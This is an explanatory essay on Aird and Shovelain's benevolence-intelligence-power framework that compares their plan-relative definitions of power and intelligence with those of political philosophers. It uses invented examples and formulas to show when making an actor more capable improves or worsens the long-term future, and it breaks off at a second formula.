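# Defining power and intelligence by an actor's plans and values, and who benefits when an actor becomes more capable

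## What does it mean to define power and intelligence by an actor's plans and values?

In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020), written for the research non-profit Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain defined power and intelligence by what an actor is trying to do. On their account, a resource gives an actor power if it helps the actor carry out its plans, and knowledge or skill makes an actor more intelligent if it helps the actor find and follow plans that fit its values. In political theory, by contrast, power usually means either an ability to bring things about or a hold over other people, and in everyday speech intelligence means some bundle of mental abilities.

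Suppose a foundation gives fifty million dollars to a group that campaigns against nuclear power. We can ask how much more the group can now do, whether that is good by the group's own values, and whether it is good for the world. The answers can differ. The group can do more, since it can hire lobbyists, buy advertising and take regulators to court. But if its members want above all to protect future generations, and closing reactors would leave those generations worse off, then the gift leads to an outcome that is bad by the members' own values. (The campaign is Aird and Shovelain's illustration, and they add that they don't really want to argue against it.) If the group is instead a front for a coal company and cares only about coal sales, the same gift is very good for the group and bad for the world.

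*Improving institutional decision making*, which discusses how to choose which institutions to work with, warns of this last case, where technically better decisions can be good for the institution but harmful by wider standards. One reply offers the hunch that people miss this problem because an organisation learns fairly quickly whether a decision was good for itself, while feedback on the decision's long-run effect on the world is much harder to get.

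An actor can be a person, a group of any size, an institution such as a government or a company, or humanity as a whole. Its values are what it ultimately wants or believes to be good. A plan is a course of action the actor has chosen, which may or may not serve its values. For example, protecting future generations is a value and campaigning against nuclear reactors is a plan, so people who share that value can still disagree bitterly about the plan. Capability means intelligence and power together. A long-term trajectory is the path civilisation takes over centuries or longer, including who shapes it and towards what. People in this discussion care which actors become more capable because of the long-term trajectory.

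### Power to do something and power over someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long disagreement about what "power" means. Some theorists define it as power over people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Others define it as the power to do something, whether or not anyone else gives way. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called a man's power "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Hanna Pitkin, defending this usage in 1972, noted that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

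Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. Steven Lukes objected in 1974 that talk of power-to hides conflict, which is what people who study power mostly care about. By 2005 he had come to treat power as a capacity that its holder might never use, with power over others as one form of it. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think power-to and power-over are different concepts that should not be merged.

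Aird and Shovelain define power as power-to, the ability to carry out one's plans. Food for a journey counts as power, even though it gives nobody control over anyone else. Political office also counts, because people often carry out plans by getting others to comply. Lukes's early worry still has some force against this kind of definition, because it covers what the grant does for the campaigners but leaves out anyone they can now overrule.

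One explanation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for the dispute is that theorists want the concept for different purposes, so a conception may be more useful in one setting than in another. It seems reasonable to judge Aird and Shovelain's definitions by their intended purpose too, which was fairly narrow.

### The three definitions

Aird and Shovelain wanted to help people find and assess actions that improve the expected value of the long-term future, meaning its average value across the ways things might go, weighted by likelihood. Such actions might include founding an organisation, choosing a career, giving away more than a thousand dollars or writing an article that many people will read. Most of them work by changing what other people do, so Aird and Shovelain ask how an action affects the benevolence, intelligence and power of the actors it reaches. They call this the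 BIP framework. It suits writing an article that changes what biotechnology researchers work on better than it suits designing a vaccine platform oneself.

Benevolence is "how well an actor's moral beliefs or values align with the goal" of making the long-term future better in expectation. In Aird and Shovelain's rough ranking, someone moved purely by impartial altruism, who gives suffering the same weight whenever and wherever it happens, is at the top. A typical person, motivated partly by self-interest and partly by common-sense altruism, is in the middle, and terrorists, dictators and active sadists are at the bottom. Benevolence in this sense differs from kindness, because someone devoted to people now alive but indifferent to everyone born later scores lower than someone who cares about both. It also doesn't depend on being right about the facts, so the anti-nuclear campaigner and a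 person who works on preventing human extinction may be equally benevolent if both sincerely want to help future generations.

Intelligence here means "any intellectual abilities or empirical beliefs that would help an actor" to "make and execute plans that are aligned with the actor's moral beliefs or values". It includes knowledge of the world, problem-solving, the ability to learn, rationality, forecasting and the ability to coordinate with others. Because beliefs count, an actor can become more intelligent by discovering that one of its beliefs is false, a change that an IQ test would not detect.

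Power is "any non-intellectual abilities or resources that would help an actor execute its plans". Examples include wealth, physical force, political power and the ability to persuade.

Aird and Shovelain warn that their terms depart from ordinary usage, that the traits overlap and affect one another, and that the framework is meant for setting priorities and avoiding harm, not for judging people's worth. They also admit that it can be hard to say how benevolent an actor is when nobody is certain how to weigh happiness, the reduction of suffering and the satisfaction of preferences. This difficulty is particular to benevolence because it is the only one of the three traits measured by a standard outside the actor. To judge a group's intelligence or power, one has to know its values and plans but need not share them.

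Intelligence is worth separating from power because it helps actors select plans as well as carry them out, while money, strength and connections mostly help with carrying them out. Aird's earlier note, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, compares gaining a billion dollars with becoming more knowledgeable and rational. Either would help a person reduce the risk of human extinction, but becoming more knowledgeable and rational is much more likely to lead the person to make that risk a priority.

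### The forest and the lava

Aird and Shovelain illustrate this with a woman leading a group of people on an island. In the example, all that matters is that the group reaches a lush forest and stays out of a pit of lava. If she is benevolent, she wants to get everyone to the forest, but a less benevolent leader may not much care where they end up, may care only about reaching the forest herself, or may even want them in the lava.

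Suppose the leader is benevolent. If she is also intelligent, she has a good idea of where the forest and the lava are, can plan a route to the forest that avoids the lava, and can solve problems along the way. If she is less intelligent, she may mistake the lava for the forest and lead people to their deaths despite meaning well. She may also choose a path to the forest that runs through the lava, or choose a good path but fail to solve a problem halfway. Even a benevolent and intelligent leader may never reach the forest without power, which on the island means the charisma to persuade the group to follow her and the strength, endurance and food to walk the route and help others along it.

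Extra food harms the group whose leader has mixed up where the forest and the lava are. With a day's food they would have turned back, but with a week's food they reach the lava. Extra charisma also does harm, because doubters who would have stayed behind now follow her. A correct map would make her turn around. The same map would also make a leader who wants everyone in the lava more intelligent, which would be disastrous for the group. So whether a gain in capability is good for the world depends on the actor who receives it, and the framework's practical advice follows from this.

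The example is simpler than the real world because only the leader has values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how humanity might reach a very good future, uses a similar example of a ship sailing to an island, but focuses on whether anyone in the crew ultimately cares about getting there. A crew is probably the better comparison for a government or a whole civilisation.

### Intelligence follows values, power follows plans

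An important difference between the two definitions is that intelligence helps with plans that fit the actor's values, whereas power helps with whatever plans the actor has.

The sincere campaigners value the welfare of future generations, and their plan is to close reactors. If the plan is mistaken, the fifty million dollars still increases their power under this definition, because it helps them carry out the plan, even though each closure makes the outcome worse by their own standards. A sound study of the effects of closing reactors might show that their plan is wrong, but it would still count as a gain in intelligence, because it would help them find a plan that does what they want. Aird's earlier note illustrates the contrast with a well-meaning driver. More intelligence may help the driver correct course, while more of anything else may just mean driving faster down a harmful road.

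Read literally, the wording doesn't clearly classify an intellectual skill that helps an actor execute a plan that doesn't fit its values. Suppose the campaigners become expert in court procedure. That is an intellectual ability, so it cannot be power. But it helps them execute a plan that doesn't fit their values, so it is not obviously intelligence either. The word "would" in the definition probably makes it intelligence, since knowing court procedure would help them with a well-chosen plan. But then a gain in intelligence can also help a well-meaning actor reach a bad outcome faster, and the difference between intelligence and power becomes one of degree. Aird and Shovelain more or less accept this. They say only that intelligence is more likely than power to affect which plan the actor chooses.

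Plato's *Gorgias* contains a very old argument for tying power to values instead. Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, thinks that orators have the greatest power in their cities because, like despots, they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and despots have the least power of anyone, because they do what they think best but hardly anything that they wish.

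Polus finds this monstrous, but he has already agreed that power is good for the person who has it, and that doing what one thinks best without intelligence is not good. Socrates then separates what people do from what they want out of it. A patient swallows nasty medicine because he wants health, and a merchant risks a sea voyage because he wants wealth. Socrates concludes that someone who acts for the sake of an object wants the object, not the act. So a despot who banishes people without understanding what will come of it may be doing what he has decided on and getting nothing he wants. If power must be good for its holder, then his ability to banish people in this way is not power.

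Socrates would say that the grant gave the campaigners no power. Aird and Shovelain would say that it gave them a great deal, and their usage is more helpful to someone deciding whether to make the grant. The reactors will close whichever definition is used, and a vocabulary in which misguided actors are powerless has no convenient word for what makes them dangerous. Under Aird and Shovelain's definition, however, an actor does not always have reason to want power. A campaigner who suspected that her plan was wrong would have grounds, by her own values, to turn the money down.

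Hobbes is closer to Aird and Shovelain. His "apparent" good is whatever looks good to the person pursuing it, so a misguided man's riches are still power. But he divides the means differently. Strength, prudence and eloquence are natural powers, since they are faculties of body or mind. Riches, reputation and friends are instrumental powers, which people gain through the natural ones or by luck and then use to acquire more. He therefore puts prudence, which Aird and Shovelain would call intelligence, in the same category as bodily strength, which they would call power.

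### Two ways of being neutral

A measure of power can be neutral in two senses. It is *benefit-neutral* if it does not depend on whether using the power is good for anyone, and *aim-neutral* if it does not depend on what the actor actually wants. On Aird and Shovelain's definition, a dictator's secret police add to his power because they help him carry out his plans, however much misery they cause. The definition is therefore benefit-neutral, but it is not aim-neutral, because how much power the police add depends on what the dictator plans to do.

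Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* offers a measure that is neutral in both ways. He proposes that an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it happens. The outcome can be anything, including something the agent has no intention of bringing about. He calls the account non-moralised because it covers rational persuasion as well as force and manipulation, and good results as well as bad ones. He wants a broad definition partly for democratic reasons, since a narrow one settles by stipulation questions that people ought to be able to argue about.

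If a pacifist movement whose plans rule out violence receives a crate of rifles, the rifles add nothing to its power in Aird and Shovelain's sense unless it sells them. By Gilabert's definition, though, the movement presumably has more power than before, because it could now determine whether certain people live or die, even if it refuses to.

The two kinds of neutrality vary independently, as four of the accounts already described show.

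| Account of power | Does it depend on what the actor wants? | Does it depend on whether the result is good or bad for someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Aird and Shovelain | Yes, on the actor's plans | No |
| Gilabert | No | No |
| Socrates in Plato | Yes, on what the holder wishes | Yes, power must be good for the holder |
| Lukes in 1974, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | No | Yes, A exercises power when A affects B against B's interests |

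In the BIP framework, Aird and Shovelain treat the question of who benefits as part of benevolence rather than part of the definition of power, so an overall judgement has to consider both. They can therefore say that a dictator is powerful and that his power is the problem.

Work on institutions has a similar division. In Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling improving institutional decision making*, value-neutral work includes building technical decision-making tools that any institution can use. Value-oriented work either brings an institution's aims closer to the welfare of the world or selectively helps institutions whose aims are already benign. The piece argues that value-oriented work typically has the clearer path to doing good, and that people who favour value-neutral work should explain explicitly how it would do good. "Neutral" here means neutral about whether the world benefits.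 A forecasting tool still helps each institution pursue its own aims, and may well help some more than others.

### Where the boundaries blur

The definitions classify simple cases well enough, but some of the other cases raised in footnotes and in the comments under the post are awkward.

Willpower is hard to classify as either power or benevolence. Aird, replying to a comment, first put it under power because it helps an actor execute its plans. He then allowed that it could arguably go under benevolence, because it changes which moral beliefs an actor acts on. Someone who believes she ought to give away a tenth of her income but never does might have good values and too little willpower to follow them, or her real values might be the ones her spending reflects. The classification matters because the framework treats more benevolence as almost always good, but more power as good only when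 certain actors have it. More self-discipline would make a dictator more dangerous, which is some reason to classify willpower as power. Gilabert also treats it as power, specifically power over oneself, and observes that it can become power over others when people let the more disciplined person lead.

Incentives fit less well into this framework. EdoArad, one of the commenters, suggested counting them as part of benevolence. Funders give academic scientists incentives to produce knowledge that is broadly useful to society, and in large organisations such outside pressure may be stronger than anyone's morality. Aird agreed, arguing that someone who acts on incentives in effect believes that one should act on them. But he conceded that it was not "a super clean fit", which seems right. If incentives are part of benevolence, a funder can make a laboratory more benevolent by rewriting a grant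 contract, without changing what any of the scientists care about. EdoArad added that intelligence and power also alter incentives, and gave the example of economic growth making people less violent.

Aird and Shovelain list persuasive ability under power, which is supposed to be non-intellectual, and the ability to coordinate with others under intelligence. Arguing well is a highly intellectual ability, but persuasion does belong with power by the test in Aird's earlier note, which is whether an ability helps the actor select plans or mainly helps implement them. Hobbes says eloquence is power "because it is seeming Prudence". Listeners think a fluent speaker is wise and give their support, whether or not the speaker's plan is any good. Eloquence therefore helps the speaker carry out the plan but does little to improve it. Aird's test sorts such cases better than the word "non-intellectual"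 does, though someone who has to defend a plan to sceptics may discover what is wrong with it. Gilabert avoids the problem by listing knowledge, rhetorical skill and money together as resources of power.

Aird and Shovelain point out in a footnote that some kinds of power can in effect buy intelligence, as when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, hires research analysts to work out which causes and organisations to fund. If the anti-nuclear group spent two of its fifty million dollars on an honest study of its own plan, the grant might end up correcting the campaign it was meant to fund. But the groups that most need such a study are perhaps the least likely to commission it. So classifying a gift as an increase in power or in intelligence sometimes requires guessing how the recipient will use it.

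A reader of Aird's earlier note raised a different doubt about money, saying that a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, while reasoning ability is something an agent brings to every situation. Aird replied that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person just as much as intelligence does. The BIP definition of power covers "abilities or resources", so it includes money whether or not money counts as part of the agent.

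Groups raise the largest difficulty. Aird and Shovelain warn that a group's benevolence, intelligence or power may be neither the sum nor the average of its members'. The point about power is familiar. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was the one compounded from the powers of many people who unite by consent, as in a commonwealth, and Gilabert notes that a worker who is very weak bargaining alone may be strong in a union. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from clever scheming. He makes a similar point about intelligence with the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel also reports that intelligence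 correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. The national comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, since wealth and schooling may also raise test scores, but Trevithick's case does show that an ability can benefit a country far more than the person who has it.

A group's values can be hard to identify even if its members' values can be added up. Aird and Shovelain observe that a company's main goals may not be the main goals of any of its directors, employees or stakeholders. For example, a hospital chain might have a charter that commits it to patients' health, managers who chase growth, and nurses who mostly want to treat people well. If the chain overbills patients to expand, that may be a bad plan for serving good values or a good plan for serving bad ones. Under the first description, better analysis might lead the chain to stop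 overbilling, while under the second it would help the chain overbill more skilfully. The definitions of intelligence and power apply only once someone has decided what the chain values, and they don't include a way to decide.

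## Does the same resource give every actor the same power?

Under Aird and Shovelain's definitions, a hospital chain's values and plans also determine how much intelligence or power it gets from a given gift. They make this point in footnotes 11 and 13, which Aird added after a commenter, Carl Shulman, observed that many resources help with some goals far more than with others.

According to footnote 11, two actors who acquire the same intellectual ability or belief may gain different amounts of intelligence, because that ability or belief may be more useful for one set of values than for another. The example is knowledge of global priorities research, the study of which world problems most deserve money and effort. Someone who wants to benefit the world can do a lot with this knowledge, but someone who wants to get rich or hurt people probably can't.

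Footnote 13 makes the same point about power, with plans in place of values. It gives no example, but a printing press can serve as one. A press adds a good deal to the power of a party that plans to win an election, but very little to that of a party that plans to storm a barracks. If the second party already owns a press and decides to stand for election instead, it becomes more powerful without acquiring anything. So on this definition, a list of what an actor owns can't show how much power it has.

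### Three actors and two gifts

The following example and its numbers are invented. A health agency plans to halve malaria deaths in its region, a profit-seeking firm plans to double its earnings, and a would-be dictator plans to take over the state. Each plan would, if it succeeded, serve its actor's values. Someone offers each actor either a sum of money or reliable knowledge of which health charities work.

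| Actor | Chance of success with neither gift | With the money | With the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 40% | 50% (+10 points) | 55% (+15 points) |
| Firm | 30% | 40% (+10 points) | 31% (+1 point) |
| Would-be dictator | 5% | 15% (+10 points) | 5% (no change) |

The money helps all three, since it can pay for nurses, machinery or soldiers. The knowledge mostly helps the agency, which can move its grants from charities that achieve little to charities that achieve a lot. The dictator gets nothing from it, and the firm gets one point, perhaps because it sells bed nets and can now guess who will order more.

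So the agency should prefer the knowledge and the other two should prefer the money. Which gift gives more power depends on who receives it. Averaging over the three plans would put the money at 10 points and the knowledge at a little over 5, but none of the three actors gains 5 points from the knowledge.

Even the money gives the three actors equal power only if we measure power by the percentage points added to each actor's chance of success. Ten points make the agency a quarter more likely to succeed but the dictator three times as likely. Aird and Shovelain don't choose a unit, but points seem natural for their purpose. They care about expected value, and raising a coup's chance of success by ten points adds the same expected harm whatever the chance was before.

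The dictator's score of zero also depends on how he plans to take over the state, so we'd need to know his plan as well as his goal to fill in the table. In his reply to Shulman, Aird acknowledged that knowledge useful to people doing good can also be useful to people trying to stop them. If the dictator plans to break villagers' loyalty to independent clinics, for example, he could use a list of effective charities to choose his targets, and the list might be worth several points to him.

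### Who is trying to get whom to do what

Scholars of international relations have had a version of this argument about countries. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin discussed how often supposedly strong states fail to get their way with supposedly weak ones, which he called the paradox of unrealized power. For example, the United States lost in Vietnam, and Israel, a small country, had a lot of influence on American foreign policy.

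Baldwin thought that analysts misjudged the resources of strong states that failed to get their way. They commonly blamed a lack of skill or will, as if the state had played a good hand badly, but he compared it to a player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons may help a country deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for a rescue at short notice when North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American ship.

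Baldwin's solution was not to call anything a power resource until someone had specified who was trying to get whom to do what. A pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Oil and uranium weren't power resources before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them. Baldwin didn't think this rule made prediction harder, since we can better judge whether an architect has enough materials once we know whether he plans to build a birdhouse or a cathedral.

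Baldwin went further than the two footnotes and argued that an asset in one setting can be a liability in another. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. America's nuclear weapons would hinder an attempt to have an American elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. In the invented example, some gifts would therefore have negative entries in the table. If the dictator's supporters hate a neighbouring country, money he is known to have taken from it might lose him five points.

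This only partly supports Aird and Shovelain. Baldwin wanted analysts to specify a task, but the task can be hypothetical, and the actor need not want to perform it. In his framework, we could ask how useful a pacifist movement's crate of rifles would be for seizing a bridge. Aird and Shovelain take the task from the actor's own plan. Baldwin gives good reasons to think that resources have no fixed worth as power, but they don't show that resources should be measured against the actor's actual plan. His subject is also narrower. He was concerned with getting other people to do things, so his account would not cover food for a journey.

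He did accept that some resources are useful in more situations than others. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high, and two-headed goats and hula hoops to rank low. But he complained that people in his field habitually overestimated how far political resources carry over from one use to another. How much differences between actors matter therefore depends on the resource. Someone giving away cash can often ignore them when estimating how much the recipient gains, while someone giving away specialised knowledge usually can't.

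### Goods that are meant to suit any plan of life

If some resources are useful for almost every plan, perhaps we could measure power by those resources without asking what each actor wants. The philosopher John Rawls needed a list of such resources in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles free and rational people would accept for their society from an initial position of equality. The people in this thought experiment don't know their place in society or what they will want from life, so they can't choose principles that favour their own plans.

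People who don't yet know their plans of life still need some idea of what would be good for them. Rawls proposed a list of primary goods, which includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He meant these to be useful whatever a person's plan turns out to be, which would give people who don't yet know theirs a reason to want more of these goods.

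Two critics replied in 1973 that the list favours some plans over others. Adrian Piper summarises both in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. One of them, Thomas Nagel, argued that the idea of primary goods is biased towards individualistic ways of life and against those that depend on how people live together. Suppose someone's idea of a good life is living in a village that farms its land in common. Giving every villager an income and the freedom to leave may serve this person badly, because so many others may use the income to leave that the village cannot survive.

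Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), objected to the assumption that everyone would prefer more primary goods to less. She argued that it would help produce a society built on a preference for more wealth, and that a person who then discovered she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable.

Rawls's reply to people who don't want more wealth was that nobody has to take it. This works better for a monk, who can give his share away and live as he likes, than for the socialist. She objects to what the pursuit of wealth has done to the society around her, and she would still live in that society if she gave her share away.

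Piper points out that both objections treat the people in the initial position as people who will live in the society they choose and may regret the choice. If they are only a device for reasoning about justice, no real socialist has been tricked. But the list still fails as a measure of power, because income would still help actual people with some plans more than with others.

According to the foreword to a later reprint of the 1971 edition, many of Rawls's revisions responded to critics, and some of them concerned the nature and justification of primary goods. In the revised version, he describes these goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. Citizenship is a particular role with its own requirements, so the revised list has a narrower basis than usefulness for any plan.

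This may be all that a theory of justice needs. T. M. Scanlon observed in a lecture on well-being that two people can be equal by Rawls's measure while one has a life that is much happier and more successful from that person's own point of view. He explained that the measure is meant to cover only the parts of life that basic social institutions are responsible for. A state can therefore have good reasons to distribute primary goods equally without believing that this makes everyone equally able to do what they want.

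### Plans cut down to fit

Defining power by an actor's plans creates a problem, because an actor can make up for any shortage by planning less. Suppose a fisherman wanted to buy a boat, gave up when the bank refused him a loan, and now plans only to mend other people's nets. He already has the needle and twine, so his chance of success is close to 100 per cent, far above the health agency's, and more money would barely raise it. It would be strange to conclude that he is more powerful than the agency, or that he lacks nothing.

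Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) raised this problem about freedom. If being free means being able to do what one wishes, then a man who can do little of what he wishes can become free by wishing for less. Berlin compared this to getting rid of a leg wound by cutting off the leg. A tyrant who trained his subjects to want only what he allows would also count as their liberator. On the negative conception of freedom that Berlin proposed instead, a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to them, whether or not they want to walk through.

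The problem is less serious for Aird and Shovelain than for a theorist of freedom, because they don't claim that people are owed power. They want to predict what an actor will do with the resources it is given. If the fisherman really would go on mending nets whatever we gave him, it is true and useful to know that giving him money wouldn't put another boat on the water.

But if someone offered him enough money to buy a boat, he might well stop mending nets and quickly return to his old plan. The same thing can happen with more dangerous people. A colonel who commands no troops may have no plan to overthrow the government because the idea is ridiculous without them. A brigade would add nothing to his power to seize the state if we measured that power by his current plans. A defence minister who reasoned this way would be making a serious mistake, since having the brigade might lead the colonel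 to form the plan.

### Powerful, or only lucky?

An actor can also get everything it wants without doing anything. Suppose the anti-nuclear campaigners still have their fifty million dollars, but the government has already decided to close the reactors. The chance of closure is 90 per cent if the campaigners do nothing and 92 per cent if they spend all the money. They are very likely to get their way, but it isn't obvious that this makes them powerful.

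The political theorist Brian Barry asked in the title of a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund explain his terms in *Power and Luck* (2005). Luck is how likely an actor is to get its way without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying would add to that likelihood. An actor's chance of success if it tries is therefore its luck plus its decisiveness, which for the campaigners is 90 plus 2. Barry measures power separately, by the range of opposition an actor can overcome, so we have to ask how the actor would do if other people wanted different things.

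Now suppose an election brings in a government that supports nuclear power. The chance of closure is 10 per cent without the campaign and 40 per cent with it. The campaigners' luck has fallen from 90 to 10 and their decisiveness has risen from 2 to 30, although their money and plan have not changed.

Neither of the two obvious measures of plan-relative power is enough to describe what the campaigners themselves can do. Their total chance of success makes them seem much stronger under the friendly government, but that government was going to close the reactors anyway. They seem much stronger under the hostile government if we measure what the money adds, as the table of the three actors did. What the money adds is still the relevant figure for a funder, and it suggests saving the grant for the hostile government.

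In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) applied this distinction to the European Parliament. They compared what the Parliament wanted with what it got. Using several models of how the EU makes laws, they asked how much of the match came from the Parliament's own power and how much from other EU actors holding similar positions. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure in which laws need its agreement, but that some of its apparent success was luck.

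Keith Dowding took Barry's idea in a more controversial direction. He defined an actor's power as the probability of getting what it wants if it acts, in all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other actors prefer. Power in this sense stays the same when other actors' preferences change, unlike luck and decisiveness. He then argued that some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that the way society is organised regularly gives them what they want without their having to act.

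Dowding's main example is capitalists in a democracy. Governments have little time to win the next election, so they avoid moving towards socialism, and capitalists benefit without having to intervene. Dowding tests whether capitalists are powerful as well as lucky by asking whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund think this badly understates the owners' power. Owners constrain politicians just by going about their business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on what owners do. Actors can also show power by not acting, as when the United States under George W. Bush declined to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. And when outcomes match a group's interests for decades, we should ask why, and "luck" doesn't explain it. Lukes and Haglund point to the Scandinavian countries, where different political choices produced a different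 distribution of income and welfare.

In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) defended his definitions against Barry's criticism, arguing that they produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation. The complaint about the word "luck" seems right to me as a point about explanation, but Dowding's test is good. An owner who would lose everything as soon as voters turned against him is in a different position from one who could move the factory abroad. If Lukes and Haglund are right about how much governments depend on business, many owners would pass the test, and Dowding should call them powerful.

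### If the actor wanted something else

Barry and Dowding hold the actor's wants fixed and vary everyone else's. Someone defending plan-relative power could vary the actor's plans as well. If the campaigners had wanted to keep the reactors open, they would probably have failed, because the government had decided to close them. This suggests that they succeeded mostly because they agreed with the government. The fisherman would fail if he tried to buy a boat, but the colonel, once he had his brigade, might well succeed if he tried to take the capital.

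The size of the concession in this defence depends on how much the plans can vary. A modest version counts only the plans an actor would form, given its existing values, if it received the resource. This version handles the cases of the fisherman and the colonel, and it still ties power to a particular actor. But it makes power harder to measure, because we have to forecast plans the actor has not made yet.

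Lukes and Haglund report that Dowding accepts that constraints shape what people prefer, but holds that their best interests are not limited by those constraints. He uses the example of Gary, Indiana, a one-company town where US Steel polluted the air. Residents may have thought that clean-air rules would cost them jobs. Nationwide pollution controls would have removed that disadvantage, so residents could have pursued both clean air and jobs. If we counted only the plans they had under the threat of losing work, we would miss how little power they had to get clean air.

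The modest version doesn't deal with Berlin's tyrant. If he has conditioned his subjects thoroughly enough, he has changed their values as well as their plans, and they would form no new plans even if he removed every restriction. Lukes and Haglund make the same point against Dowding, arguing that power can shape people's beliefs and desires and can prevent a desire from arising at all.

To explain why these subjects are powerless, we'd have to ask what they could achieve if they wanted things they don't want and wouldn't come to want. That is a question about aim-neutral power, and it is close to Gilabert's question of whether an agent could determine an outcome, whether or not the agent wants it. Lukes and Haglund would ask instead how the tyrant's rule affects his subjects' interests, including interests they don't recognise, and they admit that assessing this requires value judgements.

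So defenders of plan-relative power have to concede that an actor's present plans are not enough, and that someone must decide which other plans to consider and how much weight to give each. This may be a small concession for a funder. A defence minister, for example, needs to consider only what the colonel might plausibly try in the next few years. The concession is much larger for the tyrant's subjects, because the tyrant has made sure they will never have the plans that would reveal their weakness.

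## When does making an actor more capable make the future worse?

A funder who knows how much a grant would strengthen a group still has to decide whether strengthening it would make the world better. Aird and Shovelain offer nine rules of thumb for deciding this, which they call implications of the BIP framework. Three are about raising an actor's benevolence (how well its values fit the aim of improving the long-term future), three about its intelligence, and three about its power.

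| What increases | When this tends to help | When it may do harm | What makes the effect larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Typically, even if the actor has little intelligence or power | Very rarely | More intelligence or more power |
| Intelligence | Often, if the actor is benevolent enough | When benevolence is below some threshold | More power, which enlarges the benefit above the threshold and the harm below it |
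| Power | Sometimes, if the actor is benevolent and intelligent enough | When the combination of benevolence and intelligence is below some threshold | More intelligence, which enlarges the benefit above the threshold and the harm below it |

Much of the practical advice is about whom to help. Persuading a millionaire or a senior civil servant to care about everyone impartially does more good than persuading someone with fewer resources. Aird and Shovelain think this is a reason for movements that promote altruism to recruit successful professionals, though they worry that such movements could become or seem elitist.

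Aird and Shovelain's examples about policymakers show why increasing an actor's power has to meet a stricter condition than increasing its intelligence. Giving policymakers information about emerging technologies is probably good if they want to benefit all countries and generations, and may be bad if they are nationalistic or short-sighted. But good intentions alone don't make it safe to help a policymaker win office. A well-intentioned policymaker who also understands the risks of new technologies would probably use the office well. Another might believe that benefiting everyone requires accelerating technological progress as much as possible, and Aird and Shovelain think that helping this person win office may be harmful.

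They don't say how benevolent an actor must be before strengthening it improves the future, and they expect the threshold to vary with the kind of help. A military that is self-interested but not sadistic might be safe to teach about global priorities research but not about biotechnology. An actor might be safe to make richer but not to put in charge of a government. A funder therefore can't rely on a single list of actors benevolent enough to strengthen, and has to consider what each actor would do with the particular help being offered.

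### The two graphs, and a formula that fits the first

Aird and Shovelain illustrate the rules with two graphs. In the first, benevolence increases from left to right and intelligence from bottom to top. The expected value of the long-term future is higher in greener areas and lower in redder ones. Arrows show which way it would be good for an actor at each point to move, and longer arrows mean that moving matters more.

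None of the arrows point left, because more benevolence is unlikely to do harm. They point up, towards more intelligence, on the right side of the graph and down on the left side, where the future would be better if the actors were less intelligent. The arrows near the top are longer, because an actor's values matter more when the actor is good at acting on them.

The second graph is the same as the first except for its labels. Its horizontal axis is a "combination of benevolence and intelligence", which Aird and Shovelain don't try to define precisely, and its vertical axis is power. They warn that both graphs are rough and that readers shouldn't take the exact positions and colours literally.

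They give no formula. The one below is not theirs, and its numbers are made up, but it produces the pattern in the first graph:

V = (b − b*) × c

Here V is how much better or worse the actor makes the long-term future in expectation, b is its benevolence, b* is the threshold and c is its capability. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and capability rises from 2 to 3. V rises from 0.6 to 0.9 if the actor's benevolence is 0.7, but falls from −0.4 to −0.6 if its benevolence is 0.2.

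Each arrow shows how V responds to small changes in benevolence and capability. Increasing benevolence slightly changes V by c per unit, which is never negative, so no arrow points left. Increasing capability slightly changes V by b − b* per unit, which is negative to the left of the threshold and positive to the right. The arrows get longer as c increases.

The formula is most useful when we aren't sure how benevolent an actor is. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an applicant's benevolence is 0.7 and a 30 per cent chance that it is −1. V is linear in benevolence, so only the average matters in this model. The average is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.4. Each unit of capability the funder adds therefore does 0.21 of expected harm, even though the applicant is probably benevolent.

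With these numbers, the funder would need to be about 82 per cent sure that the applicant is good for a grant to do more good than harm in expectation. If the applicant's benevolence in the bad case were 0.2 instead of −1, 40 per cent would be enough. So a funder should put at least as much effort into asking how bad an applicant could be as into asking whether the applicant is probably good.

### Why money can't rescue a bad plan

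The formula leaves out an important kind of actor. Anyone with benevolence above 0.4 gets a positive V, however ignorant they are, so the well-meaning leader who walks her group into the lava can't appear in it. To include her we need to separate the quality of an actor's plan from its power to carry the plan out. A second formula, also made up for illustration, does this:

V = q × p

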